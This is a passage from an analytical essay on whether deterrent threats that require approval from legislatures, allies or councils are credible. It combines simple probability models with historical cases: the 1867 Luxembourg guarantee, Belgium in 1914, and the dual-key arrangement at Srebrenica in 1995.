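Suppose the legislature authorises intervention before any crisis, as Congress did for Formosa in 1955. The government now needs only the two allies' approval, and q rises from 0.343 to 0.49, which is enough to deter. The authorisation still deters if the challenger sees up to an 18% chance that the legislature will withdraw it, because q stays above 0.4.

The benefit of the early vote depends on how much the approvers' refusals overlap. If all three would refuse in the same circumstances, the early vote changes nothing, because the allies would still stop the government in those cases. If their refusals never coincide, the early vote raises q from 0.1 to 0.4.

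Asking the legislature early also carries a risk. Suppose it is as likely to say yes early as late, and the challenger hears the answer. A government that needs three approvals will face an invasion if it waits, because a 0.343 chance of action is too low to deter the challenger. Asking early gives it a 0.7 chance of preventing the invasion, so it has nothing to lose by asking. If a government needs only two approvals, the 0.49 chance of action is enough to deter the challenger as long as nobody knows what the legislature will say. An early vote would bring a 0.3 chance of a public refusal that invites the attack, so this government has reason to delay the vote.

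### Where the challenger will apply pressure

The challenger can try to change these probabilities. Under an all-of rule, it needs only one refusal. Tsebelis's account of veto players helps to show which refusal it will seek, although he was writing about legislation, not bribery or intimidation.

Suppose the government needs approval from both its legislature and the northern ally. The challenger's expected payoff from invading is -0.9, so it does not invade. If either approver were certain to refuse, q would be zero and invading would be worth 4. The challenger would therefore pay up to 4 for a refusal, and because it needs only one, it will look for the cheapest. The cheapest target may not be named in the commitment. Tsebelis normally counts each party in a coalition government as a veto player, so the target could be a small party in the ally's cabinet.

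The challenger can also bring q under the threshold without making any approver certain to refuse. Lowering one approver's probability from 0.7 to below 0.57 is enough. When the approvers differ, the challenger usually gains most by pressuring the one less likely to agree. If the legislature had a 0.9 chance of agreeing and the ally 0.55, q would be 0.495. Bringing it down to 0.4 would require lowering the legislature's chance by 17 percentage points, or the ally's by only 11.

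A k-of-n rule makes blocking action more expensive, since it takes n − k + 1 refusals. If any two of three approvals are enough, one bought refusal leaves the government needing both of the others. The chance of action is then 0.49, which is still enough to deter the challenger, so it has wasted its money unless it buys a second refusal. Tsebelis describes a similar effect in parliaments that contain a party opposed to every government. If one of six equal parties always votes no, a majority of four out of six requires four of the remaining five.

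The party that made a commitment can sometimes bypass an approver that refuses. When President Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances proposed by a right-wing government, its parliamentary majority introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not veto. A government cannot do this if it has only one lawful way to go to war.

### Approval that comes too late

If the challenger can conquer the neighbour in three weeks, an ally's consent in the fourth does nothing to stop it, so the model treats late approval as refusal. Suppose that each approver has a 0.7 chance of agreeing and that 80% of approvals arrive in time. The chance of getting timely approval from any one approver is then 0.56. If two approvals are required, the chance of action, q, falls to 0.31, which is no longer enough to deter the challenger. To keep q above 0.4, about nine in ten approvals would have to arrive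 in time. If any two of three approvals were enough, q would still be 0.59, partly because the government could act without waiting for the slowest approver.

The chance of action also depends on whether the approvers decide at the same time or in sequence. If each approver takes ten days and the conquest takes twenty-five, three approvers who deliberate at the same time leave q at 0.343. If each waits for the one before, the last answer comes on the thirtieth day, so q is zero even if all three are willing. Dulles estimated that American help would take three to five weeks, but Dien Bien Phu fell thirteen days later.

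A committer with plenty of time could also ask again. If it could ask every approver who refused once more, with a fresh 0.7 chance of agreement, the chance of getting each approval would rise to 0.91, and the chance of getting all three to about 0.75. Assuming the same 0.7 chance the second time is optimistic, because someone who has refused once will probably refuse again. Still, the possibility of a second request gives the challenger another reason to choose objectives that it can take quickly, and perhaps to propose talks while it takes them.

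Absence can have the same effect as lateness. Some votes in the European Parliament require an absolute majority of all members, so an absence is in effect a no vote. Tsebelis calculated that if a quarter of the members are absent, a proposal needs two-thirds of those present, and if half are absent, it needs all of them. The Parliament's leaders responded by concentrating floor votes on Wednesdays. In an emergency, a committer could face the same difficulty if a legislature is in recess or an ally is between governments.

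### What the model leaves out

The model treats the government's resolve as fixed, and so far we have assumed that the government is certain to act once it has its approvals. If that chance were only 0.8, the overall chance of action with two required approvals would be 0.8 × 0.49, or 0.392, and the challenger would invade. Resolve may also change with the approvals, since a vote in favour can reveal or strengthen a government's willingness to fight. The multiplication does not include this effect.

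The model also assumes that the challenger's estimates are accurate. Suppose the true chance of each approval is 0.7. If two approvals are needed and the challenger puts each at 0.6, it will estimate the chance of intervention at 0.36 and attack, though an accurate estimate would have deterred it. If three are needed and it puts each at 0.75, it will estimate the chance at 0.42 and decide not to invade, even though invading would have been worthwhile. Ellsberg considered estimates of payoffs and risks to be subjective, and concluded that making a threat succeed is an art outside the scope of logic.

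The probabilities are hard to justify even in domestic policy, where there is far more experience. Pressman and Wildavsky's model made the success of any federal programme seem paradoxical because so many approvals were needed. Alexander (1989) re-examined the model in *Improbable Implementation* and concluded that this result depended on its assumptions and computations, that its probability estimates had no empirical basis, and that it fitted only one special case of how programmes proceed. The same criticism applies to the 0.7 used here, since nobody in 1954 could have put a defensible number on the British cabinet's willingness to fight in Indochina. The upper limit on an all-of rule is safer to rely on, because a planner who knows only that one approver is unlikely to agree can conclude that the intervention is at least as unlikely.

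## Can needing approval make a threat more credible?

A vote for war can make a government more willing to fight, or show a challenger that it was willing all along. Either effect may outweigh the risk of losing the vote. Suppose a government threatens to defend its eastern neighbour, and the challenger puts the chance of intervention at 0.3. The government then announces that it will act only if its legislature agrees. The challenger thinks the legislature has a 0.6 chance of agreeing, and that a government with a vote behind it has a 0.9 chance of acting. The challenger now puts the chance of intervention at 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. If it takes a chance of at least 0.4 to deter the challenger, the conditional threat would succeed where the unconditional one would fail.

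How realistic this is depends on why a yes should raise the chance of action so far.

### What a vote can reveal

Suppose the government would fight in 30 of 100 possible crises, and the vote has no effect on what it wants to do. Requiring a vote cannot add to the 30, so the chance of intervention before the vote is still at most 0.3. If the legislature approves intervention in 60 of the crises, including all 30 in which the government would fight, the chance after a yes vote is 30 in 60, or 0.5. A vote that only reveals resolve therefore cannot produce the 0.9 in the example. It also does nothing to deter a challenger who has to decide before hearing the result.

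A vote on intervention can deter an invasion if it takes place before the challenger decides whether to invade. In 60 of the 100 crises, the challenger learns that approval was granted, puts the chance of intervention at 0.5, and does not invade. In the other 40, it learns that approval was refused and invades. Without the vote, it would have invaded in all 100.

After the legislature approves, the challenger's estimate can be at most its original estimate divided by the probability of approval. If the legislature always approves, the estimate stays at 0.3 because the vote carries no information. A legislature that approves only a third of the time could raise the estimate to 0.9, but it would publicly refuse the other two-thirds of the time. To raise the estimate above 0.4, the legislature must refuse more than a quarter of the time. Approval is therefore persuasive only if the legislature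 might refuse, and it can be more persuasive when refusals are more frequent.

Schultz (2014), in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises*, first published in 1998, applied similar reasoning to political parties. In his model, a government and an opposition party competing for votes both declare publicly whether they support using force, and the rival state draws conclusions from both declarations before acting. An opposition that thinks the government is bluffing, or about to start an unpopular war, can usually gain by saying so, and it gives up that opportunity if it supports the threat. A government that expects opposition has less reason to bluff. Ramsay, in *Politics at the Water's Edge*, also modelled how domestic opposition can reveal a government's private information to a rival, and attributed the message's credibility to democratic competition being public.

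Some statistical evidence suggests that needing approval can make a threat more credible. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) report that Schultz's later analysis of crises showed that democratic leaders seldom make irrevocable threats unless the opposition party agrees with the policy. They concluded that such threats tend to succeed because the target sees a country united behind a policy that suits its power and interests. This explanation gives less credit to the approval itself, since the country's power and interests might have persuaded the target without any vote.

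An opposition party may also have goals unrelated to the crisis. Shea, Teo and Levy (2014), in *Opposition Politics and International Crises*, assumed that the opposition controls some political resources and uses them to pull policy towards its partisan interests. They illustrated the model with the undeclared naval war between the United States and France in 1798. If an opposition is holding out for something unrelated to the crisis, its refusal reveals little about whether the country would fight, but it can still stop the government from fighting.

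The signal also works only if the opponent understands it. The legal scholars Nzelibe and Yoo accepted that a vote in Congress can convey a signal, but argued that in a dispute with a non-democracy or a terrorist organisation it makes more sense for a president to act alone, because such an opponent is less likely to respond to the signal. Snyder and Borghard worried that people tend to see the other side as more united than it is, and to attribute its behaviour to its character when the cause is its circumstances. A dictator who thinks that legislatures do as they are told will learn nothing from a vote in favour, though he may learn something from a vote against.

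The same reasoning applies to an international council. Its members have less stake in the neighbour's survival than the government does, and some may be friendly with the challenger, so their consent would be hard to dismiss as a show of loyalty. But if a friend of the challenger has a veto and always uses it, the council will never consent, even though its consent would be extremely informative. To be useful, a council needs members who are hard to persuade but can be persuaded.

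### What a vote can change

The figure can reach 0.9 only if the vote makes the government more willing to act. The vote would most plausibly do this by spreading the blame if the war goes badly.

In *War and Responsibility*, Hulme (2025) calls the political damage from a failed intervention "Loss Responsibility Costs". A president who goes to war without Congress's authorisation bears most of this damage himself. If Congress has formally authorised the war, its members share the damage, so the president has less to fear from fighting. Members know this, so they often prefer to encourage a president to intervene while avoiding a vote on it.

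American practice since 1950 fits the argument fairly well. Truman committed the country to the Korean War without congressional authorisation, and presidents have since used force hundreds of times without a vote. But Hulme found that no president began a full-scale war that way in the following seven decades. He also measured the opinions members of Congress expressed in tens of thousands of floor speeches about nearly two hundred crises, and found that presidents who acted alone nearly always had informal support in Congress. The exceptions were isolated strikes and deployments that put few American lives at risk.

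Hulme argues that Congress still constrains presidents' decisions about war, and does so most where the risks are greatest. He was responding to scholars who believe that Congress has lost control over war. They point to Panama in 1989, Kosovo in 1999 and Libya in 2011, where presidents ordered significant operations without its legal authorisation. There have been few full-scale wars to test Hulme's argument, however, and presidents may ask for a vote mainly when they have already decided to fight. In that case the vote would reveal their resolve without adding much to it.

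A legislature's approval does more to convince a challenger when the threatened response is large. If the government threatens a single air strike, approval adds little to the chance that it will happen, because the government could order one anyway. If it threatens a long war, its chance of acting without approval may be close to zero, and approval could raise that chance a great deal. In 1954 Eisenhower treated sending forces to Indochina as a decision that needed approval from Congress.

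American law seems to have the same effect. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* explains that the executive branch judges whether it needs Congress's approval partly by the expected nature, scope and duration of the fighting. Under this test, the president can order a wide range of operations against weak opponents without that approval, but could need it for even limited ones against a major power, where policymakers most want credible threats. Formal powers may not be all that matters, since Waxman's study of presidents' power to threaten force argued that Congress influences those threats more strongly, and in different ways, than people usually suppose.

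A tripwire force such as the Berlin garrison is another way to try to change the approver's mind. If the loss of a garrison on the neighbour's border raised the legislature's chance of agreeing from 0.6 to 0.9, the chance of intervention would rise from 0.54 to 0.81. But casualties can also turn a public against a war. Hulme cites research showing that combat deaths bring more attention and resistance, and that democratic leaders are especially sensitive to casualties. If voters responded to the garrison's loss by asking why it was there, and the chance of approval fell to 0.4, the chance of intervention would be 0.36 and the challenger would invade. The research mostly concerns wars already under way, so it is only indirect evidence about how a legislature would react to a first attack, but it does suggest that the challenger has to guess whether losing the garrison would make approval more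 or less likely.

### Does a condition hand the leader an excuse?

The case against approval conditions rests largely on audience costs, the domestic political penalty a leader suffers for making a threat and not carrying it out. The idea comes from Fearon (2013), *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, first published in 1994. He modelled a crisis as a contest in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment, and the penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation continues. A bluffer has reason to avoid increasing that penalty, so a leader who keeps escalating shows that he is probably serious. The penalty may also grow so large that a leader who began by bluffing comes to prefer fighting to backing down. If both sides reach that point before either has learned how determined the other is, they go to war.

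Suppose the government would lose 2 if the neighbour fell and 5 in a war to save it, so it would rather stay out. If it has made a public threat and would lose another 4 at home by breaking it, staying out would lose it 6, so it fights. Now suppose it also needs the legislature's approval. If the legislature refuses, the government can stay out without breaking its word, and it loses only 2. If the legislature agrees, the penalty for staying out applies again and may be larger than 4, because the leader has no excuse left.

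So far the condition has weakened the threat only by the chance of a refusal. But this government is better off with a refusal, because it loses 2 if the vote fails and 5 in the war that follows an approval. Its leader therefore has a reason to encourage a refusal, and a challenger that sees this will think approval less likely.

The argument is only as strong as the audience costs that the condition removes, and Snyder and Borghard doubted that these are large. They reviewed the crises after 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states, and looked closely at those most likely to support the theory, such as Suez in 1956, where Britain and France had issued a clear ultimatum. They found hardly any evidence of audience costs at work. Leaders generally avoided threats that would commit them. Voters cared about whether the policy was good and about the country's honour, and much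 less about whether the leader had kept his word. Snyder and Borghard also found no case in which a public that opposed using force then punished a leader for an empty threat.

Schultz argued that leaders who fear the penalty for backing down make only threats they can carry out, so the penalty is seldom seen. Snyder and Borghard answered that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that historians can then see what happens to those leaders. They also noted that leaders leave themselves many ways out. A leader can claim that the threat didn't cover what the opponent did, or that the opponent has given something up elsewhere. He can also say that he is bowing to the opinion of others, as Anthony Eden did when he deferred to Eisenhower over Suez. A refusal from a legislature or an ally would give him a clearer excuse of the same kind.

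In contrast, *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) uses a strategic model to estimate audience costs from countries' behaviour, and finds that higher costs help a country to stand firm and lead its opponents to back down. Higher costs also encourage the country to start more disputes, since it expects to win them. The two results may differ partly because of method. A model that infers audience costs from who backs down could also pick up other pressures on a leader, including a public that wanted a hard line before anyone made a threat. Snyder and Borghard tried to separate these pressures from audience costs by reading the history of each crisis.

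If Snyder and Borghard are right, needing approval weakens a threat less than the excuse argument claims, because voters would often have forgiven the leader for backing down anyway. The approver's view of the war then matters more, since a government whose voters and legislature want to fight would have trouble staying out whether or not it had promised to intervene.

### How voters treat an excuse

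Survey experiments have tested how forgiving voters are. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues recruited 2,226 people online in the summer of 2014. Each person read one of six versions, chosen at random, of a scenario in which one country invaded another and an American president responded. The researchers then compared the share who approved, strongly or somewhat, of how the president had handled it.

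| What the president said first | What the president did | New information cited | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States would stay out | Stayed out | No | 51% |
| The United States would send forces | Stayed out | No | 29% |
| The United States would send forces | Stayed out | Yes | 65% |
| The United States would send forces | Sent forces | No | 53% |
| The United States would stay out | Sent forces | No | 41% |
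| The United States would stay out | Sent forces | Yes | 51% |

The president lost 22 points for making an empty threat, compared with 16 in an earlier experiment by Michael Tomz on which the survey was modelled. But a president who gave a reason for backing down did better than one who had never made the threat. Breaking a promise to stay out was also unpopular, though less so, which suggests that people dislike inconsistency itself, not just the decision to stay out.

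The president's stated reason was that new information showed intervention was not in the national interest and that military experts agreed. Levy and colleagues tested the two parts separately in a follow-up survey. Each reduced the penalty, and the new information reduced it slightly more. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had used the same wording in 2012, with weaker results. In their survey, 33% approved of a president who never got involved, and 39% approved of one who threatened, cited new information and backed down. The difference was too small to rule out chance.

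None of the six groups read that a legislature had refused consent, so the experiment tests only a related excuse. A refusal might work even better, since a president who had said from the start that he needed a vote would not be contradicting himself. It might also work worse if voters suspected that he wanted to lose the vote. Party loyalty would probably not decide whether voters accepted the excuse, because Evers, Fisher and Schaaf found in *Is There a Trump Effect?* that supporters of both parties punished President Trump about equally for backing down from a threat.

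Snyder and Borghard objected more generally that a questionnaire draws attention to the broken threat in a way the news may not, so such surveys could overstate the penalty. Surveys could also overstate how well an excuse works, because a neutral narrator presents it, while a real president's opponents would publicly call it feeble. Levy and colleagues' respondents were also young, with 86% under 44, although the researchers found similar results within subgroups. The 36-point gap between backing down with and without a reason is still large enough to take seriously. A challenger who knew of it would expect a leader with a decent excuse to survive politically, and so to be tempted to use it.

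### Do states keep conditional promises?

Alliance treaties give a longer record of conditional commitments, though scholars disagree about how to read it. In the 1980s, Sabrosky and then Siverson and King checked whether states joined their allies' wars and found that they did so in only about a quarter of cases. Leeds, Long and Mitchell, in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, pointed out that many treaties apply only to particular enemies or regions, and many do not require anyone to fight. When they checked what each treaty promised, they found that states kept their promises 74.5% of the time.

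Their figures cover 1816 to 1945. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the period to 2003 and found a much lower rate, according to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. States honoured 50% of their commitments over the whole period and 41% of their defence pacts. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data imply a rate of zero for the United States after 1945.

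Storm found that last result hard to believe, since most American alliances have lasted and many countries still rely on them. She thinks the method is partly to blame. It counts an alliance only when one of its members is in an interstate war, so it leaves out pacts that deter every attacker. It also requires the ally to join the war, so sending arms, money or a naval escort counts as a failure to help. And large datasets tend to sort treaties into types without examining all of their terms. When India attacked Pakistan in 1971, for example, both Pakistan and the United States belonged to the South-East Asia Treaty Organization, but the American obligation covered only communist aggression and so did not apply. Storm says a separate 1959 agreement with Pakistan did commit the United States.

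These percentages also don't measure the overall chance of intervention, which is what matters to a challenger. A state that stays out because a condition is unmet has kept its promise, but it has not fought the challenger. Suppose the 74.5% is the chance that an ally intervenes once its treaty applies, and the treaty's conditions hold in half of the attacks the challenger could make. The chance of intervention is then 0.5 × 0.745, or about 0.37, which is too low to deter a challenger with a threshold of 0.4. An ally that promised to intervene in any circumstances and did so only 60% of the time would give better protection, even though its record of keeping promises would be worse.

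Challengers prefer to attack where they expect the alliance to fail, so the wars that occur probably make allies look less dependable than they are. Because of this selection problem, the studies can't show whether adding conditions to a treaty makes attack more likely. They do suggest that a state's promise is more reliable when the state has specified what it is promising.

A related question is whether the need for domestic consent makes democracies better allies. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute, argues that reliability depends on the strategic situation and on opportunities to renege, not on democracy. This weakens the case that a parliamentary vote makes a promise firm, though it need not mean that votes are useless. A government with a hostile power on its border may win the vote easily and then fight,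 and observers would credit the vote even though the country would have fought anyway because of its location.

### Restraining the ally

So far we have treated the neighbour as a passive victim, but a government that promises to defend its neighbour may encourage it to pick a fight, and then have to join in. Scholars call this entrapment. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, describes how a commitment can embolden a protégé to take risks with its adversary, making the protector more likely to have to intervene.

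Suppose the neighbour is thinking of raiding the challenger's border. It gains 3 if the government comes to its aid in the war that follows, and loses 5 if it has to fight alone. If q is the chance that the government intervenes, the raid is worthwhile when 3q is larger than 5(1 − q), which means q is above 0.625. The challenger is deterred when q is above 0.4. A chance of intervention between 0.4 and 0.625 therefore deters both of them, and 0.54 falls in that range. A 90% chance would deter the challenger but make the raid worthwhile.

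Doubt about intervention can restrain an ally, but it also weakens deterrence when the ally has done nothing wrong. An approver can reduce this problem by agreeing more readily when an attack is unprovoked. Suppose the legislature has a 0.8 chance of agreeing after an unprovoked attack but only 0.2 if the ally started the conflict, and the government acts on nine in ten approvals. The chance of intervention is then 0.72 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, which deters the challenger from attacking and the ally from starting a conflict.

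The challenger can respond by making its own attack look provoked. If it can fool the legislature half the time, it faces an average chance of intervention of 0.45 and is still barely deterred. If it can fool the legislature two-thirds of the time, the chance falls to 0.36 and the invasion goes ahead. The restraint therefore works only if the legislature can quickly find out who started the fighting.

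Leppo's dissertation on how states negotiate alliances, *Crafting Commitment*, treats precise terms as one of the tools states use to manage the risks of entrapment and abandonment. Precise terms might reassure the neighbour about the cases they cover and warn it about those they leave out. Trager argues that a statement of support can convey resolve through its effect on the neighbour's conduct, without relying on reputation or money already spent. A protector unwilling to fight would be reckless to embolden a neighbour that might drag it into a war, so public backing is evidence that a protector means to fight. But on this account, conditions that reduce the danger of being dragged in also make the statement safer for a bluffer, and so less convincing.

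### When approval helps and when it hurts

Requiring approval makes a threat more credible when a × r is larger than b, where a is the chance of approval, r is the chance of action after approval, and b is the chance the challenger gives to action if no approval is needed. If r is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the approver only needs to be more than one-third likely to agree. If b is 0.8, the approver has to be about 89% likely to agree, and if b is above 0.9, requiring approval can't help. A government that nobody believes therefore has the most to gain from requiring approval, while one with a record of fighting for its friends will usually weaken its threat by doing so.

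Each additional approver is less likely to make the threat more credible. Suppose the government in the opening example also seeks approval from an ally that has a 0.6 chance of agreeing, independently of the legislature. The chance of intervention drops from 0.54 to 0.324, which is only slightly higher than with a threat that requires no approval, and too low to deter. The legislature's consent already gives the government most of the political cover it can get, so the ally's consent would add little.

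How much a government gains from needing approval depends on when it asks. Approval before a crisis can reveal resolve, spread the blame and remove the leader's excuse for not acting, all while the challenger is still deciding what to do. If the government asks only after the trigger event, as President Obama did over Syria in 2013, the challenger has already acted on its own estimate of whether the government would intervene, and a reluctant leader may be hoping for a refusal.

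However, legislators who approve intervention in advance cannot yet know whether their neighbour will have provoked the attack. They could limit their consent to unprovoked attacks, but someone would still have to decide during the invasion whether it was provoked.

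## How have other commitments that needed several approvals failed?

In 1954 the United States set conditions that it then could not meet, but other commitments have failed for different reasons. The European powers guaranteed Luxembourg in 1867, but the British government read the wording as giving an invader a say in whether anyone would fight it. In Bosnia the United Nations and NATO both had to approve each use of air power, and NATO did not bomb at Srebrenica until the afternoon the town fell. President Obama drew a red line over Syria in 2012 but asked Congress for approval only after an attack had crossed it.

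### Luxembourg's collective guarantee

In early 1867 France tried to buy the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg from its ruler, the king of the Netherlands. Prussia, which kept a garrison in the fortress there, objected, and France and Prussia came close to war. A conference in London settled the dispute in May. Prussia agreed to withdraw, the king agreed to demolish the fortress, and Luxembourg became permanently neutral.

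The British foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, had brought a draft in which the powers promised only to respect Luxembourg's neutrality. According to the protocols printed with the Chambre des Représentants' *Traité de Londres du 11 mai 1867 relatif au grand-duché de Luxembourg*, the Prussian delegate, Count Bernstorff, complained that this left out the European guarantee his government had been counting on. He hoped Luxembourg would get the same guarantee as Belgium and proposed a sentence placing its neutrality under the "collective (or common)" guarantee of the signatories. Stanley preferred his own version, but most of the delegates supported Prussia and the British cabinet gave way. The final text kept the word "collective" and made Austria, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Prussia and Russia guarantors.

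Two days after the signing, the prime minister, Lord Derby, told the House of Lords that Britain had no separate duty to enforce the treaty, according to Hansard's *Duchy of Luxemburg the conference*. He went further in a June debate, recorded in Hansard's *HL Deb 20 June 1867 vol 188 cc144-58*. He said that the only powers likely to violate Luxembourg's neutrality were France and Prussia, which were both guarantors, and that if either did so, "the obligation on all the others would not accrue".

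Derby treated the guarantee as requiring every guarantor's approval, including the invader's if the invader was a guarantor. An invader will not agree to a war against itself, so the guarantee could apply only to an attack from outside the group. A member of the Commons had already suggested the emperor of China as a possible outside attacker. Lord Houghton pointed out, in Hansard's *HL Deb 04 July 1867 vol 188 cc966-79*, that nobody had drawn up the treaty for fear of Spain, Greece, Denmark or Sweden.

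Under pressure from Houghton, Derby changed his argument. He said that a collective guarantee bound the powers jointly, so no single power had to go to war if the others disagreed, and each could use its discretion after a violation. Stanley had told the Commons much the same in June, calling the guarantee "limited liability" and more of a moral sanction than a duty to make war (Hansard's *HC Deb 14 June 1867 vol 187 cc1910-26*). He said that there would be no violation if the other powers joined Britain, and that Britain did not have to make up for their absence if they declined.

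Other peers thought that the treaty required more. The table shows what each reading would have meant if Prussia had marched in.

| Reading of the guarantee | If every other guarantor was willing to act | If Russia refused to act |
|---|---|---|
| Derby in June: all guarantors must act, including the violator | Nobody has a duty | Nobody has a duty |
| The Duke of Argyll: Britain must act if all the rest call on it | Britain has a legal duty | No legal duty arises |
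| Earl Russell: a moral duty arises if the wronged power appeals for help | The others should demand a withdrawal and if necessary fight | The duty remains, but depends on circumstances |
| A separate guarantee, like Belgium's | Each power has a duty | Each remaining power still has a duty |

Under Argyll's reading, the invader has no veto, but the other six guarantors must still all agree. If each had an independent 70% chance of agreeing, the chance of all six agreeing would be about 12%.

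Derby had a good legal argument for the distinction. In 1856 seven powers guaranteed the Ottoman Empire "in common", and fifteen days later Britain, Austria and France signed another treaty guaranteeing it "jointly and severally". The second treaty would have been pointless if the first had already bound each power individually. Russell, who remembered the negotiations, did not dispute this. But the argument is little evidence of what Prussia thought it had obtained. Derby said the Prussians had chosen the word "collective" themselves, but Bernstorff had chosen it while asking for a guarantee like Belgium's. Derby also used the term inconsistently. In May he called Luxembourg's older guarantee, which protected the Dutch king's possession of it, collective, and in June he called it joint and several.

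Russell reported that people in Prussia were saying it was no use signing a treaty with England. Lord Granville asked why Prussia would have gone to war for a clause that exposed Britain to so little. The Spectator had complained within a week of the signing that Britain had either pretended to give a security or taken on a very dangerous duty. Stanley defended the clause as the alternative to immediate war, saying that without it the French and Prussian armies would already have been facing each other. He may well have been right, in which case the vague wording ended the crisis because Prussia and Britain could read it differently, though Luxembourg would suffer for that vagueness if anyone ever invaded.

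When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain took more care over Belgium. It signed one treaty with Prussia on 9 August and a matching one with France two days later, published as The London Gazette's *Treaty between Her Majesty and the King of Prussia* and The London Gazette's *Treaty between Her Majesty and the Emperor of the French*. In each, Britain agreed to help defend Belgian neutrality if the other belligerent violated it. An invader could not block British action, because Britain would be acting under its treaty with the invader's enemy. Neither army invaded Belgium. Luxembourg had no such treaties, and in December Bismarck accused it of unneutral conduct and threatened to stop respecting its neutrality. The Austrian chancellor, Count Beust, answered that the signatories should investigate together, according to Project Runeberg's *Neutrality*. Prussia did not carry out the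 threat.

### Luxembourg and Belgium in 1914

German troops entered Luxembourg on Sunday 2 August 1914. That morning the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, told the German ambassador that Britain did not want to intervene, and that it was largely up to Germany to keep Britain out by not invading Belgium or sending its fleet into the Channel (From the Heart of Europe's *Asquith’s notes, 2 August 1914*). Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, had the 1867 treaty on Luxembourg examined and concluded that no signatory had to defend the country unless all of them did, so its violation "entailed no obligation upon us to take action" (quoted in The Lonsdale Battalion's *A Popular History of The Great War*).

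Germany gave Belgium twelve hours to answer an ultimatum, and Belgium refused to let German troops through. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, had already asked France and Germany whether they would respect Belgian neutrality. France said that it would unless another power violated it first, and Germany avoided answering. On 4 August 1914 Britain demanded an assurance from Germany, did not get one, and declared war that night.

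Comparing Belgium with Luxembourg does not quite isolate the effect of the kind of guarantee, although both were small neutral neighbours with the same invader. Article 7 of the *Treaty of London, 1839* made Belgium an "Independent and perpetually Neutral State", and a companion treaty put this under the guarantee of five powers without adding that each was bound separately. The Luxembourg guarantee differed only in one adjective and in what British ministers had since said about it. Britain also had much more at stake in Belgium. In his speech of 3 August, recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 03 August 1914 vol 65 cc1809-32* (1914), Grey quoted Gladstone's view that a guarantee does not bind a party regardless of its situation when the time comes to act. He then argued at length from the danger of one power dominating the coast opposite Britain. A British government that wanted to fight for Luxembourg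 could have done so, since even Derby had said that any guarantor was free to.

Separate guarantees have also failed. Derby recalled that in 1832 Belgium had asked the five powers to enforce their settlement with the Dutch, and only Britain and France used force. In 1914 Belgium's guarantee brought Britain into the war, or at least helped to, but it did not deter Germany. The Luxembourg guarantee could hardly have deterred Germany or brought Britain in.

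### The two keys in Bosnia

In 1993, during the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina, the UN Security Council declared Srebrenica and five other places "safe areas" and gave its peacekeeping force, UNPROFOR, a mandate to deter attacks on them. The UN Secretariat estimated that deterring attacks with ground forces would take about 34,000 more troops, but the Council settled for 7,600 and relied on the threat of air power to make up the difference. Resolution 836 allowed member states to provide that air power in close coordination with the Secretary-General. NATO supplied the aircraft, and both NATO and the UN had to approve any attack, an arrangement known as the "dual key".

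But a request needed more than two decisions. When the Dutch battalion in Srebrenica wanted close air support, meaning an air attack on forces attacking the peacekeepers, it applied to the UN headquarters in Tuzla. Tuzla passed the request to UNPROFOR in Sarajevo, which passed it to the UN's regional headquarters in Zagreb. There the force commander, the French general Bernard Janvier, advised the Secretary-General's civilian representative, Yasushi Akashi, who could give the UN's approval. NATO also had to consent. Anyone along the way could stop a request, and each office normally waited for the one before it.

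These people had recent reasons for caution. In late May 1995 NATO bombed an ammunition depot near the Bosnian Serb capital, and the Serbs seized several hundred UN personnel and chained some of them to likely targets. UN commanders then received orders to put their troops' safety ahead of the mandate. The writer Florence Hartmann, quoted in FAMA Collection's *BSA Offensive on the Safe Zone*, says that from then until late July only the UN's political leaders could authorise the wider attacks known as air strikes.

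The attack on Srebrenica began on 6 July. *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), Secretary-General Kofi Annan's report to the United Nations General Assembly, describes it day by day.

| July 1995 | Bosnian Serb forces | Air support |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Shelled the town and attacked an observation post | UN officials discouraged the Dutch request |
| 8 | Overran the post | Sarajevo turned down another request |
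| 9 | Came within about a kilometre of the town | The UN warned them not to attack a new Dutch blocking position |
| 10 | Attacked in spite of the warning | Tuzla and Sarajevo approved a request, and Zagreb deferred it |
| 11 | Took the town | Zagreb approved a request around midday, and NATO dropped two bombs in the afternoon |

The request on the evening of 10 July got furthest before it stalled. Janvier consulted his staff and put off the decision after the Serb infantry stopped for the night. The Dutch commander believed heavy air strikes would begin early the next morning and told the town's leaders so. At dawn he was waiting for aircraft, while Tuzla was waiting for a request from him. NATO planes had been in the air since early morning but had returned to Italy to refuel by the time Akashi approved the attack.

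After the two bombs fell, the Serbs threatened to kill the Dutch soldiers they had captured and to shell the crowds of refugees. The Dutch defence minister telephoned Akashi and asked him to stop the bombing, and he did. The Dutch government in practice had a veto too, although it was not one of the two keyholders, and the Serbs' threats made it use that veto. Unlike the garrison in West Berlin, the captured peacekeepers gave their governments a reason to hold back.

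In the following days Bosnian Serb forces murdered the town's men and boys. At least 8,372 people were killed, according to Global Issues' *UN establishes International Day of reflection for Srebrenica genocide* (2024). Annan said in a statement published by the United Nations (2000) that the victims "had been led to believe that the United Nations would ensure their safety". A failed promise of protection may leave people worse off than no promise if it persuades them to stay where they are.

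### How much was the procedure to blame?

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Srebrenica rapporteur report* (2015) records that former officials who met that year to discuss the disaster agreed that the dual key was cumbersome and had hampered an effective response. This fairly describes 10 and 11 July, but on 6 and 8 July officials turned requests down, and a faster procedure would only have brought the refusals sooner. FAMA Collection's *BSA Offensive on the Safe Zone* adds that UN officials in Sarajevo and Zagreb thought the Serbs wanted only the southern part of the enclave. They may have been right at first, but on 9 July, after his troops had met little resistance and no air attack, the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić authorised them to take the town itself. The early refusals probably did more damage than the later confusion, because by 11 July two bombs or even twenty might not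 have turned the attackers back.

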